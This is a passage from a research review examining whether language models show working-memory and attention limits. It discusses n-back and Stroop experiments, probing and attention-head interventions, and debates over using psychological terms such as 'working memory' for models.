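The rapid improvement after four examples shows that the features contain useful information about each change. The researchers describe this as quick calibration. A second task would also be easy to learn to recognise from four examples, because they inserted the same block of instructions every time. Adding distractors made the context and the question less alike in the model's activity, while adding a second task made them more alike.

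The score also does not reliably track the loss of accuracy, which is another reason to suspect recognition. Indirect references lowered accuracy on the chains by 36.9 points, yet they were the hardest kind of load to detect. In the table of accuracies, only adding distractors to the analogies caused a larger drop. Second tasks lowered accuracy much less, and the score detected them almost perfectly. Llama's maths prompts with the three words to remember must therefore have scored high, even though Llama did much better on them.

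The researchers also made a version of the score that predicts falls in accuracy. Given two conditions, it correctly identified the one that lowered accuracy more 86.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the original score and 50% for guessing. This is better evidence that the features relate to falls in accuracy. However, the test used new problems with the same alterations, so the new version could succeed by recognising an alteration and predicting how much it usually lowers accuracy.

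In a stricter test, researchers would compare prompts with the same alteration and check whether the model fails more often on those with higher scores. They could also change prompts in conspicuous but harmless ways and check whether the score stays low.

### Whether reducing the load score helps

If the score reflects a cause of the errors, suppressing the activity behind it should prevent some of them. Gupta and colleagues identified a direction in the model's activity that predicted greater harm from load, then reduced activity along that direction while the model read the context. They tested this in 12 settings, combining two Qwen3 models, three kinds of load and two sets of documents.

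The average F1 score rose by 0.42 points, while steering in a random direction lowered it by 0.03. The paper gives no margin of error for the average, but we can estimate one from the standard errors of the separate settings. If the 12 results are independent, the standard error of the average is about 0.13, and the gain is clearly above zero. But the settings share models and documents, so their errors may be correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be about 0.37, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

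The gain was more than two standard errors above zero in only one setting. F1 rose by 1.76 points there (standard error 0.71), but the random direction also raised it by 1.33 points. The two largest gains make up more than half of the total, and the gains in the other ten settings average 0.19 points.

The gains are also much smaller than the losses. Adding 49 irrelevant contract passages lowered Qwen3 32B's performance by 26.4 points, and steering recovered 0.87. The researchers have therefore yet to show that the score identifies a major cause of the errors. The model could still be overloaded, since a weak or badly aimed intervention could explain the small recovery.

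### What a Stroop test can show about attention

Claims that models run short of attention need a test in which the right information competes with something else. Psychologists often use the Stroop task, which dates from 1935. People see colour words in coloured ink and name the colour of the ink. If the word "red" is in blue ink, they have to say "blue" and ignore the word. Researchers compare these trials with ones where the word matches its ink, or where a neutral string such as XXXX replaces the word.

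People name the ink colour of a word more slowly when the word spells a different colour, but they usually get it right. *Pulse Focus* (2026), which analysed data from 466 adults, reports a delay of about 114 milliseconds and accuracy above 95%. Reading is a habit, which *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes as a default response shaped by frequency or practice, and people must override it to name the ink. Even in people, the delay does not show where the conflict arises, because interference can occur at several points between starting the task and responding, as *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) notes.

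Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the task to models that can read images and published the results in June 2026. Each image contained 1 to 40 words, and the models had to either read the words or name their colours. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) lists five conditions: matching colours, conflicting colours, a mixture of both, neutral office words and strings of X.

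*AI fails classic attention test*, published in PNAS Nexus, reports how accurately models named the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour. GPT-4o was correct on 91% of the words in lists of five, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. In lists that mixed these conflicting words with others, accuracy on the conflicting words dropped to nearly zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

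The models named the colours of XXXX strings almost perfectly. This control shows that they could identify the colours and report a long list of them. A limit on the number of items a model can attend to would have lowered this score too. Words that match their ink colour are a weaker control, because a model can name the colour correctly just by reading the word.

### Why a model might read the word instead

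When a model must name the ink colour but answers "red" for the word "red" in blue ink, it may have failed at selective attention, interpreting the task correctly but not giving priority to the ink. It may also have misinterpreted the task, had trouble with how the word or colour was represented, or continued a pattern from its earlier answers.

A model may answer wrongly because it misread the instructions. The question "What color is the word in this image?" could refer to the ink colour or the colour the word names. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) deliberately used this ambiguous question and found that most models were markedly less accurate when the two colours differed. In one Qwen2 model, the effect persisted under two wordings, but its size depended on how specific the question was. Ambiguity can therefore explain some of the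 errors, but probably not all.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on a text version of the Stroop task, in which they had to report a colour label and ignore a colour word. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% when the label and word matched to 55.5% when they conflicted. For people doing the ordinary task, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

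That average could come from every model reading the word on about a third of items, or from a third of the models doing so every time. Occasional errors would suggest that a model failed to select the label, while constant errors would suggest that it misunderstood the task, as with the model in Hu and Lewis's study that always did 1-back. In a further analysis, Hou and colleagues excluded models that did badly on matching items, but they warn that doing well on these items doesn't prove comprehension, because a model can get them right by reading the word.

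The effect was also much smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Conflict lowered their accuracy by 4.3 points more than it did people's, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 points less to 14.2 points more. Larger models may be better at selecting the right information or at understanding the instructions, but this result can't show which.

*Tokenisation and perception.* A text model might favour one answer because it is a single token while the other is split into several. An image model might lose a colour when it converts the picture into vectors. Poor colour perception is unlikely to explain Patel and colleagues' results, because the scores for XXXX were near-perfect. For text, Wang's *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) keeps the possible answers the same.

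In one example, the prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but "hospital" competes with it because of the ordinary meaning of "doctor". In the control, the prompt defines a less suggestive word, such as "class", as "forest". The test compares the probabilities of "forest" and "hospital" in both conditions, so a difference in how those two words are split into tokens cannot explain the result.

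All 11 models and versions that Wang tested showed interference. On average, the familiar meaning reduced the odds of the right word over its rival by a factor of about 4 to 15. Interference was greater when the model ordinarily preferred the rival more strongly. The difference in the number of tokens had no reliable effect (p = 0.69). This supports competition from a learned association. But the relationship between preference and interference did not appear when words were redefined as their opposites, the case Wang considers closest to the Stroop task.

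This kind of interference doesn't always cause a mistake. In the "doctor" example, Gemma 2 2B still strongly favored "forest", the right answer, much as a person names the ink color correctly after a slight delay.

When a model names the colours of forty words in a list, its input for each answer includes its earlier answers. If it reads a few words instead of naming their colours, those mistakes may act as examples of the wrong task, as early mistakes did in Hu and Lewis's n-back test. This could explain why Patel and colleagues' models did worse on longer lists, especially mixed ones, where some words match their colours and reading them gives the same answer as naming the colour.

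To test this, researchers could show the same forty words and ask only for the colour of the thirtieth. If the model answers correctly, its earlier answers probably caused the failure. If it still reads the word instead of naming the colour, competition within the image is the more likely cause. Patel and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the lack of a mechanism for maintaining a goal, and they describe transformer attention as "fundamentally limited" in the published abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. The scores alone don't support a conclusion about the transformer's design. Patel also told Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task", and said that more training data would probably help.

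*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) provides some evidence that earlier answers affect later ones. Hu showed 13 models images of two coloured words and measured the probability they gave to the second ink colour. When the second word conflicted with its ink, 12 of the models gave that colour a higher probability if the first word had conflicted too. People show a similar improvement, which psychologists often attribute to increased control after a conflict. According to the abstract of Patel and colleagues' study, models fail to increase control as interference grows, so the two studies seem to disagree.

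The second answer may improve after a conflicting word because that word makes the task clear, not because the model increases its control. When the word "red" appears in red ink, the answer "red" could come from reading the word or naming the ink. When the word and ink conflict, only the ink colour is correct. Hu accepts that conflict may have helped the models understand the instructions. Replacing the first word with a coloured XXXX would test this, since it would also make the task clear but would involve no conflict. If the second answer improved just as much, increased control would not be needed to explain the improvement.

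In one of these models, InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu disabled a group of internal features that were more active after a conflict. Errors on a conflicting word rose from 17.5% to 59.2% when it followed a matching word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it followed another conflicting word. Errors on matching words barely changed. The features might resolve conflict, or they might be needed to name any colour, since a model can answer matching words just by reading them. Repeating the test with a coloured XXXX, which can't be answered by reading, would distinguish these possibilities.

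## Looking inside the model for the cause of the limit

When a language model answers "match" to a lure in the n-back task, we can't tell from the answer alone what went wrong. Suppose the letters in a 2-back test are r, t, k, r. The model should compare the last r with the t two places back, but it says "match" because of the r three places back. Its attention mechanism may have failed to single out the t and retrieved the neighbouring r as well. Or it may have found the t, but information about the first r affected the answer by some other route.

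Gong calls these the precision account and the interference account. Both predict extra errors on lures, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to choose between them.

### How attention weight spreads

The precision account starts from softmax, the formula that turns attention scores into weights:

weight of item j = exp(s_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k / τ)

Here s_j is the score of item j, and the sum runs over all the items. The temperature, τ, is normally 1. Lowering it exaggerates the differences between scores, which shifts weight toward the item with the highest score.

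Suppose a model attends to eight letters. The target scores 4, its two neighbours score 3 because their positions are similar to the target's, and the other five score 0. The target then gets 55% of the attention weight, each neighbour gets 20%, and the other five share 5%. Adding twelve more letters that score 0 reduces the target's share only to 49%, and the neighbours still take most of the weight the target loses. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67 in the eight-letter case raises the target's share to 68%.

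In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that attention must spread out if the input is long enough. If the scores of n items differ by at most δ, no item can receive more than e^(δ/τ)/n of the weight, where τ is the softmax temperature. This limit shrinks towards zero as n grows. In Google's Gemma 2B, δ averaged 5.69 across the attention heads on a file of about 4,000 tokens. A head with that spread of scores can give no token more than about 7% of its weight.

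An n-back prompt with three worked examples has only about 300 tokens. At that length, the same head could put about half of its weight on one token, and the Gemma head with the widest spread could put nearly all of its weight on one. The proof therefore doesn't show that a 24-letter test is long enough to cause errors.

### One attention layer and two

Gong and Zhang proposed the precision account in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024), after training very small transformers on n-back. Their main model had a single layer with one attention head. They trained 50 copies for each n from 1 to 6, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of n. During training, attention gradually became concentrated on the letter n places back, and the models were more accurate at positions where that letter received more attention.

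Gong and Zhang used entropy, the sum of −w × ln(w) over all the weights w, to measure how widely attention was spread. Entropy is 0 when one letter gets all the weight. It is about 1.2 in the eight-letter example above, and would be 2.08 if the eight letters shared the weight equally. In the trained models, total entropy rose with n while accuracy fell. The researchers connected this to the theory that attention, rather than storage, limits human working memory.

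These are correlations, and a model that has only partly learned a task is likely to have both diffuse attention and low accuracy. Most versions with a second layer or more heads scored above 95% at every n. Gong and Zhang took the slight remaining declines as a sign that the limit is inherent to transformers, but warned against comparing such simple models directly with pretrained ones.

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer that solved working memory tasks perfectly, but a diverse set of pretrained models did worse as the load increased (*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*). Since those models have many more than two layers, the transformer's basic design can't be the cause. They must have learned a less reliable way to do the task.

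A two-layer model can divide the task into two steps. The first layer copies the letter from n places earlier into the current position's vector, and the second compares it with the current letter, without competition from the rest of the sequence. Gong trained such models and found that d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every n from 1 to 6.

A model with only one attention layer can't do this, even if it locates the target perfectly. Suppose it always gives half its attention weight to the current letter and half to the target, and bases its decision on the average of what they contribute. A t and a d then score halfway between two t's and two d's. The mixed pair can't score lower than both matching pairs, so no cut-off separates all matches from all non-matches. When Gong imposed fixed weights of this kind on trained one-layer models, d′ fell to about zero.

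The one-layer models had instead learned to detect a match from how much attention the target attracted. How precisely they distinguished neighbouring positions predicted neither their lure errors (correlation −0.03) nor their d′ (−0.05). Replacing softmax with a formula whose weights don't have to sum to one flattened the decline, so competition for attention weight plays some part in these models. But even in these models, precision explains less than the 2024 study suggested.

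Gong also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that can't look back at the text and has to carry everything it needs in a fixed-length list of numbers. With 32 numbers, d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as n rose. With 512 numbers, it stayed at 7.9 or above. More storage solved the problem, as one would expect if the smaller network was running out of it.

### Where attention falls on missed matches

Gong then compared the two accounts in 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. These results depend on d′, which combines two rates. The hit rate is the share of matches that the model reports as matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. *Effects of age in a cognitive-motor dual task*, a study of n-back in people, defines d′ as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve,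 measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

At 2-back, Pythia 1.4B had a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. Its d′ was therefore z(0.88) − z(0.15) = 1.17 + 1.04 = 2.21.

The false alarms were concentrated on lures. At 2-back, the median model answered "match" to 79% of the lures one place away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches. Even Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model, accepted 63% of these lures and only 1% of other non-matches.

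To find out which attention heads matter for the task, Gong ran each model on pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter, so that one required "match" and the other "no match". Copying a single head's output from the first run into the second shows how much that head contributes to the answer. At 2-back, copying only the most important head's output recovered between 16% and 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

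Gong next measured where the five most important heads attended when a model missed a true match. If the precision account were right, their attention should have been off target. Gong counted the heads as locating the target if its line in the prompt received at least as much attention as either adjacent line.

| Outcome | Share of trials on which the heads located the target (median model) |
| --- | --- |
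| Correctly reported matches | 88–91% |
| Missed matches at 2-back | 84% |
| Missed matches at 3-back | 93% |
| Missed matches at 4-back | 92% |

The heads located the target about as often when the model missed a match as when it reported one correctly. A failure to locate the target therefore can't explain most of the misses.

Gong also trained a classifier to read the answer from the heads' outputs. On 41–57% of misses, attention was on the target, but the classifier already read the wrong answer from the heads' outputs. On another 27–43%, it read the right answer, but later layers lost it.

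The standard for locating the target is lenient, because the target only has to get at least as much attention as each of its two neighbours. A head that gave 10% of its weight to the target, 9% to each neighbour and the rest to other parts of the prompt would pass. Its output could still be a blurred mixture of letters, which is close to what the precision account describes. Measuring attention can't rule this out, but researchers can test it by sharpening the attention.

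The medians also don't describe every model. In Qwen2.5 14B, attention was off target on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Gong left GPT-2 Large out of the medians because its top heads attended to none of the three lines. The heads that Gong identified in the largest model may not be the ones that matter most, since disabling the top ten lowered its d′ by only 0.48 at 2-back, compared with 1.61 for Pythia 1.4B. Either other heads find the target in that model, or the model often fails to find it.

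### Information that a model has but may not use

A lure and a true match contain the same letter and differ only in position. To test whether the models encode this position, Gong used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal vectors. Gong trained the probe to tell matches from lures using the vector at the current letter.

| Measure (median model) | 2-back | 3-back |
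| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC of the model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| AUC of the probe at its best layer | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| The model's false alarms on lures that the probe identified as lures | 95% | 86% |

The models' own preferences were barely better than guessing (0.5), but the probe almost always identified where the matching letter had been, even when the model had accepted the lure. The information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. The result was weaker in some older models, and in the smallest GPT-2 the probe detected only 53% of the lure false alarms at 3-back.

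This doesn't show that the models could use this information in their decisions. A probe is a separate program that researchers train with the right answers, and it may pick up a trace that nothing in the network responds to.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences about 80% of the time, a rate similar to that for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with.

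In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT, an earlier language model, to see whether its predictions changed. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but deleting the directions that carried this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. A probe could also detect detailed parts of speech with 90% accuracy. Deleting the directions that carried those reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 56%. The probe detected both properties well, but only the parts of speech mattered to BERT's predictions at that point in the network.

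Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, raise another problem with inferring a bottleneck from a probe that outperforms the model. Suppose a model always gives "no" a score of 0, and gives "yes" a score of −1 when yes is correct and −2 when it isn't. It will always answer "no", so a probe that reads the correct answer from its vectors will do much better. But the correct answer hasn't been lost on the way to the output, because it can still be read from the score for "yes". The model would answer correctly if it said "yes" whenever that score was above −1.5.

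This example doesn't undermine Gong's comparison, which measures how well the model's preference for "match" over "no match" ranks the trials, whatever the cut-off. The imaginary model would have an AUC of 1, whereas the median real model had 0.63, so the position of the matching letter is mostly absent from the models' preferences. We can't learn from the probe whether the models would answer correctly without the competing letters.

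### Sharpening attention and removing distractors

To test that, Gong changed the models' activity. One change, sharpening, lowered the temperature of the three most important attention heads, which should help if their attention is too diffuse. Another, suppression, targeted the distractors, meaning every earlier letter except the target. Gong found the 19 directions in the model's vectors that distinguish the 20 letters from one another, then removed half of each distractor's activity along those directions at every layer. This made the distractors' letters harder to identify but kept their places in the sequence.

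| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
| --- | --- |
| Sharpening the top three heads (temperature 0.67) | +0.05 |
| Flattening the top three heads (temperature 2) | −0.32 |
| Removing half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Removing random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Removing the target's letter content instead | −1.54 |
| Replacing the outputs of the top ten heads with their average | −0.93 |
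| Doing the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |

The figures for flattening and for removing the target's letter come from 2- and 3-back, and the others from 2- to 4-back. Suppression raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n. In Pythia 1.4B at 2-back, the hit rate rose from 88% to 90% and the false-alarm rate fell from 15% to 3%, so d′ rose from 2.21 to 3.16.

Gong sharpened only three heads but removed distractor content everywhere. To address this difference, Gong also changed the temperature of every head at once, in 30 combinations of model and n. Sharpening gave the best result in two combinations, and slightly flatter attention gave the best result in 19. If diffuse attention were the main cause of the errors, sharpening should have been best more often than flattening.

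Gong explains the difference with a simplified equation for d′:

d′ = (signal + bias) / √(distractor variance + other variance)

The signal is how far a true match shifts the decision. The bias is negative when distractors make non-matches look like matches, as lures do. In an invented example, the signal is 3, the bias is −1, and the variance is 1 from distractors and 0.56 from other sources, which gives a d′ of 1.6. Removing half of the distractors' content halves the bias and cuts their variance to a quarter, which raises d′ to 2.8. Sharpening an attention head removes only the distractor content that this head passes on, so it removes little if the head already attends mostly to the target.

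By this equation, removing all the distractor content should work even better, raising d′ in the example to 4. In the real models, complete removal raised d′ by a median of 0.46, less than the 0.60 from removing half. Gong says the equation doesn't explain this. Removing the content must also do damage that the equation leaves out.

The random control is weaker than it looks, because nineteen random directions out of at least 512 contain less than 4% of a distractor's letter content on average, so removing them hardly disturbs the model. The control shows that it matters which directions Gong removed, but a better control would remove an equal amount of some other information. The removal method can matter too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, with the method Elazar and colleagues had used, removing random directions did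 more harm than removing the intended information in two cases out of three. This didn't happen with two more precise methods.

Xiong and colleagues had already found that suppressing information about the items improved performance. They argue that models hold several items in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones, rather than copying out the item they need. When Gong used the same type of suppression, which removes a single direction, d′ rose by a median of only 0.11. Both studies found an improvement, but its size depends heavily on how much the experimenter removes and where.

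Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, found related evidence when they tested models on recalling entity-task pairs, eight at a time. When a model answered wrongly, a probe identified the right task about 20 percentage points more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. The probe was still wrong on most of these trials, so the right answer was much harder to recover than in Gong's n-back tests.

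In a version with six pairs, the researchers pushed the model's activity towards the task the probe had identified, without giving the probe the correct answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models. Pushing in a random direction repaired only 2–18% of the errors. This shows that information a probe recovers can change a model's answers, but the unmodified model may not use that direction.

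### Why attention to a lure doesn't settle the question

On 91–96% of false alarms on lures, a line next to the target, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target did. The precision account seems to predict this, but Gong rejects it for pretrained models, arguing that the attention heads search for the current letter rather than for a position. The search leads to the line that contains that letter, which is the target on a true match and the lure on a lure trial.

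On this view, attending to the lure is not a mistake. Someone who wants to know whether a friend visited exactly two days ago might look up the friend's name in the visitors' book and then check the date. Finding an entry from three days ago is a normal part of the search, and the error is answering yes without using the date. The probe suggests that the models have computed the equivalent of the date, and sharpening the search would only make it favor the same entry more strongly.

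Gong supports this with attention data from correctly rejected non-matches, where the heads located the target only about 25% of the time. Evidently the heads can attend to other lines without causing an error. But most non-matches contain no lure, and heads that favoured one of the three lines at random would locate the target a third of the time. A comparison with lures that the models correctly rejected would be more informative. If the heads attended to those lures just as strongly, attention couldn't explain the difference between the errors and the correct answers.

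The suppression experiment has a related weakness. Gong removed letter content at every layer, and the heads use that content to search. Once the lure looks less like an r, the current r may attend to it less. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reduced attention to the lure rather than from a cleaner decision after the attention step.

Researchers could test this by recording the attention weights in an unmodified run, then holding those weights fixed while removing the distractors' content. If d′ still rose by about 0.60, the interference would have to arise after the search. If most of the gain disappeared, attention would be more involved than Gong concludes. Researchers could also force the top heads to attend to the target on lure trials. Sharpening can't do this and, as Veličković and colleagues point out, makes matters worse when the wrong item has the highest score.

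The two main pieces of evidence also concern different errors. The finding that the model attended to the target comes from missed matches, while the benefit of suppression comes almost entirely from fewer false alarms. These fell from a median of 23% to 9%, while the hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%. (Gong reset the cut-off for "match" after each change, so how the benefit divides between false alarms and hits depends partly on where the cut-off fell.) No single experiment shows a model attending to the target, making an error, and then answering correctly once the distractors are gone.

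False alarms are also more common than misses. If a third of the letters were matches, as in Gong's earlier tests, Pythia 1.4B made between two and three false alarms and about one miss in a typical 2-back sequence.

There is therefore strong evidence against the idea that these models fail because their attention is too blurred, and strong evidence that the content of other letters contributes to the errors. Gong's summary that models find the target but misread it fits most of the misses. It fits the lure errors less well, because in those the models find a matching letter in the wrong place and don't use its position.

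### Limits of the evidence

Gong studied one task. In all the attention analyses and interventions, Gong gave the models the correct answers to earlier letters, which helps stop weaker models from drifting towards an easier task. Models don't get this help in ordinary use. Four Qwen2.5 chat models showed a similar decline when they received one letter per turn, but Gong didn't look inside them for the cause.

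All 15 models come from older families. Suppression helped the larger ones more, and it raised Qwen2.5 14B's d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, better than the model's unaided score at 2-back. But disabling the top heads had less effect in larger models, and Gong accepts that the account of individual heads may not hold above 14 billion parameters. The models that Wang, Tomlin and colleagues tested were nearly perfect at up to 3-back, so newer systems may make few errors of this kind except on a harder test.

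Interference may also cause models to give an old value when a prompt has updated a category's value many times. N-back experiments can't establish this, because the right answer in n-back is always a fixed number of places back, while a category's latest value can be any distance back. A researcher could easily adapt Gong's method to test it by weakening the old values inside the model, leaving the latest one intact, and checking whether the model then answers correctly.

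## Deciding whether a mechanistic explanation replaces the psychological one

Suppose language models fail at n-back mainly because other letters interfere with the answer. Someone could conclude that the models have no working memory limit, only interference. Someone else could reply that the limit consists of interference. They agree on the experimental results but disagree about what a mechanism implies for a psychological claim.

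A mechanistic explanation replaces a psychological one when it shows that the behavior has a different cause, but not when it describes how the psychological limit works. Hu and Lewis found a different cause when they discovered that Qwen 1.5 14B was doing the 1-back task under 2-back instructions. This misunderstanding explains the model's low score whatever its memory is like. Interference during retrieval may instead describe how a working memory limit works, since some psychologists explain human working memory in the same way. On their accounts, as Gong describes them, people still have the items available, but the items compete when people try to use them.

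Finding one cause of a failure doesn't rule out another. If a model misunderstood the task, its score is no longer evidence of a memory limit, but the model may still have one.

### When two explanations compete

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for dismissing a mental explanation as superfluous. It must compete with a non-mental explanation, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the non-mental explanation must be better.

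Showing that a mechanistic explanation competes with a psychological one is harder than it looks. Most people accept that a woman's thirst and the activity of her neurons can both explain why she reached for a glass. A critic who thinks a mechanism rules out a psychological description of a language model must either accept the same conclusion about people or explain why models are different.

Sometimes a mechanism hides a capacity that a system has. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe small transformers trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The networks had already formed a general method for adding, but answers they had memorised earlier still hurt their performance on new sums. Later in training, the memorised answers disappeared and performance improved, so testing the networks too early would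 have underestimated their ability to add.

The models performed better when Gong weakened the competing letters, which could mean that they have a good memory that interference hides. But if working memory capacity is the ability to reach relevant information despite interference, as Kane and colleagues hold, then taking the interference away removes what the test should measure.

### Predicting something new

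A psychological term adds something if it predicts results on new tasks that researchers would not have expected from the mechanism alone. Researchers can test this by choosing a task on which the term and the mechanism lead to different predictions, and writing down both predictions before the experiment.

The word-length test in *Unable to Forget* doesn't separate the two predictions well, because longer values also give a model more tokens to copy. If a model copies each token correctly 98% of the time, it will get 98% of one-token values right but about 85% of eight-token values. Lower accuracy on longer values would therefore be weak evidence for the psychological term.

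Human memory was a poor guide to whether old or new values would cause more interference in models, but the result was not predicted from the mechanism either. Chattaraj and Raj proposed their mechanistic explanations after seeing the results and did not check them inside the models. One explanation is "attention sinks", early positions that attract attention whatever they contain. This could be tested by putting a page of unrelated text before the list, which should reduce the advantage for first values if attention sinks cause it.

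A more demanding test would combine n-back with mental arithmetic. Gong describes a mechanism in which the content of other letters corrupts a decision about letters. That mechanism gives no reason to expect more lure errors when the model also has to work out an unrelated sum, but a working memory shared by both tasks would. The model would have to use the sum in the same answer as the letter judgment, because otherwise it could postpone the arithmetic until it had judged the letter. If harder sums produced more lure errors in several model families, that would justify using the psychological term. If they made no difference, "interference between similar letters" would describe the findings well enough.

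A psychological explanation has to be compared with the mechanism as researchers currently describe it, because a complete description of a model's parameters would predict the probability of every answer, and no psychological term could improve on that. Even with a complete description of a thermostat's parts, though, it is useful to know that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees. This lets us predict what will happen when someone opens a window, whether the thermostat is electronic or mechanical. "Working memory" would be useful in the same way if it allowed predictions across models with different designs.

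### "Just" predicting tokens

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue against the common view that psychological descriptions don't apply to a language model because it is just predicting the next token. They call this view "Justaism", a label from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and reply that a simple goal can produce a complicated system. Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, so by the same reasoning people would be "just next-child producers". They add that most current models are also trained in other ways, for instance on human ratings of their answers.

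The comparison with evolution shows the argument is invalid, but it doesn't show that models have any particular capacity. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that they make no positive case. They also exempt critics who document specific deficits or who have a theory of what models lack, such as the view that models handle the form of language but not its meaning.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "just predicting tokens" is too general an explanation. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so predicting tokens is not an alternative to doing arithmetic. They accept that simplicity can decide between explanations when other things are equal, but here they are not equal. Token prediction can explain any output afterwards, but it can't be used to predict what a model will get right. It also can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B did so much better than Qwen 1.5 14B at 3-back,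 since both models predict tokens.

An explanation based on a model's training can compete with a psychological one when it is specific. For example, if GPT-4.1's few false memories came from descriptions of the original experiment in its training data, they should disappear with new word lists. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly accept that models report having experiences because their training text contains many such reports.

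Bender (2024) raises a different objection, that the metaphor of the computer as a brain is one of the ways the AI industry dehumanises people. She quotes the complaint that this kind of comparison allows "the human mind less complexity than is owed". No memory experiment could answer this objection, because it concerns how the comparison affects our view of people. It is a reason to prefer a plainer term wherever one would do.

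*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises AI research for mistaking artifacts for theories of cognition or even for minds, and psychology for weak theory and relying too much on tasks and effects. The early n-back work on ChatGPT is open to both criticisms. It found a familiar effect on a familiar task and inferred a capacity limit, without a theory of what in the model was limited.

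In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro asks sceptics to name a measurable result that would change their minds, and to apply the same standard to people and animals. Naming the result in advance can make their position testable. Those who credit models with working memory should likewise be able to name a result that would make them withdraw the claim.

Gilestro is also wary of objections based on how a system works when the system performs well. This wariness makes sense for intelligence, which Gilestro defines by what a system can achieve. It is less helpful for working memory, because some definitions of working memory specify how it works.

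### Capacities that work differently in people

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if people solve the problem differently. In their example, a model that looks up memorised sums can't add, because it will fail on new ones, but a model with a general method can, even if no person adds that way. They also object to definitions that specify what a capacity must be made of. If working memory had to be made of neurons, no experiment on a language model could be relevant.

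It would therefore be chauvinism to deny that a model has working memory merely because it can look back at the text or repeat fifty digits. But we can recognise a competent adder without asking how people add because sums have right answers, and there is no right answer to how a memory should fail. A claim that a model has a human-like limit is a claim that its limit resembles ours, and Millière and Rathkopf's argument gives no reason to ignore differences in mechanism when judging that resemblance.

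In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) are concerned about terms such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. They exempt "memory" because its meanings in computing and psychology have separate histories and readers are unlikely to confuse them. "Working memory" needs more care because the term implies predictions about distraction, second tasks and reasoning, whereas a laptop's memory is only storage.

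Shevlin and Halina also argue that knowing how a machine produces an answer may not tell us which psychological term fits, because psychologists disagree about what the term refers to in people. They discuss ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict the behaviour of simple simulated agents. It passed a false-belief test, which is supposed to require understanding that others can be mistaken. Psychologists would describe it as reading behaviour rather than attributing beliefs. The result was still valuable because it showed that a system can pass such tests by reading behaviour alone. Similarly, models that repeat long lists perfectly show that copying is enough to pass a digit span test.

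Researchers can also describe one mechanism with two different psychological terms. Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* that induction heads, which help language models continue repeated text, resemble a psychological model of how people remember past events. Psychologists distinguish this episodic memory from working memory, and the two would be tested differently. Recalling one item should bring back its neighbours if the heads work like episodic memory, while a demanding second task should interfere with them if they serve as working memory.

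When neither label helps predict anything, a new term may be better, as Shevlin and Halina suggest for some machine abilities. Ravulapalli and Chadha's "binding capacity" is a good example because it describes what their test measures without implying anything about reasoning or distraction.

### A stricter standard for working memory

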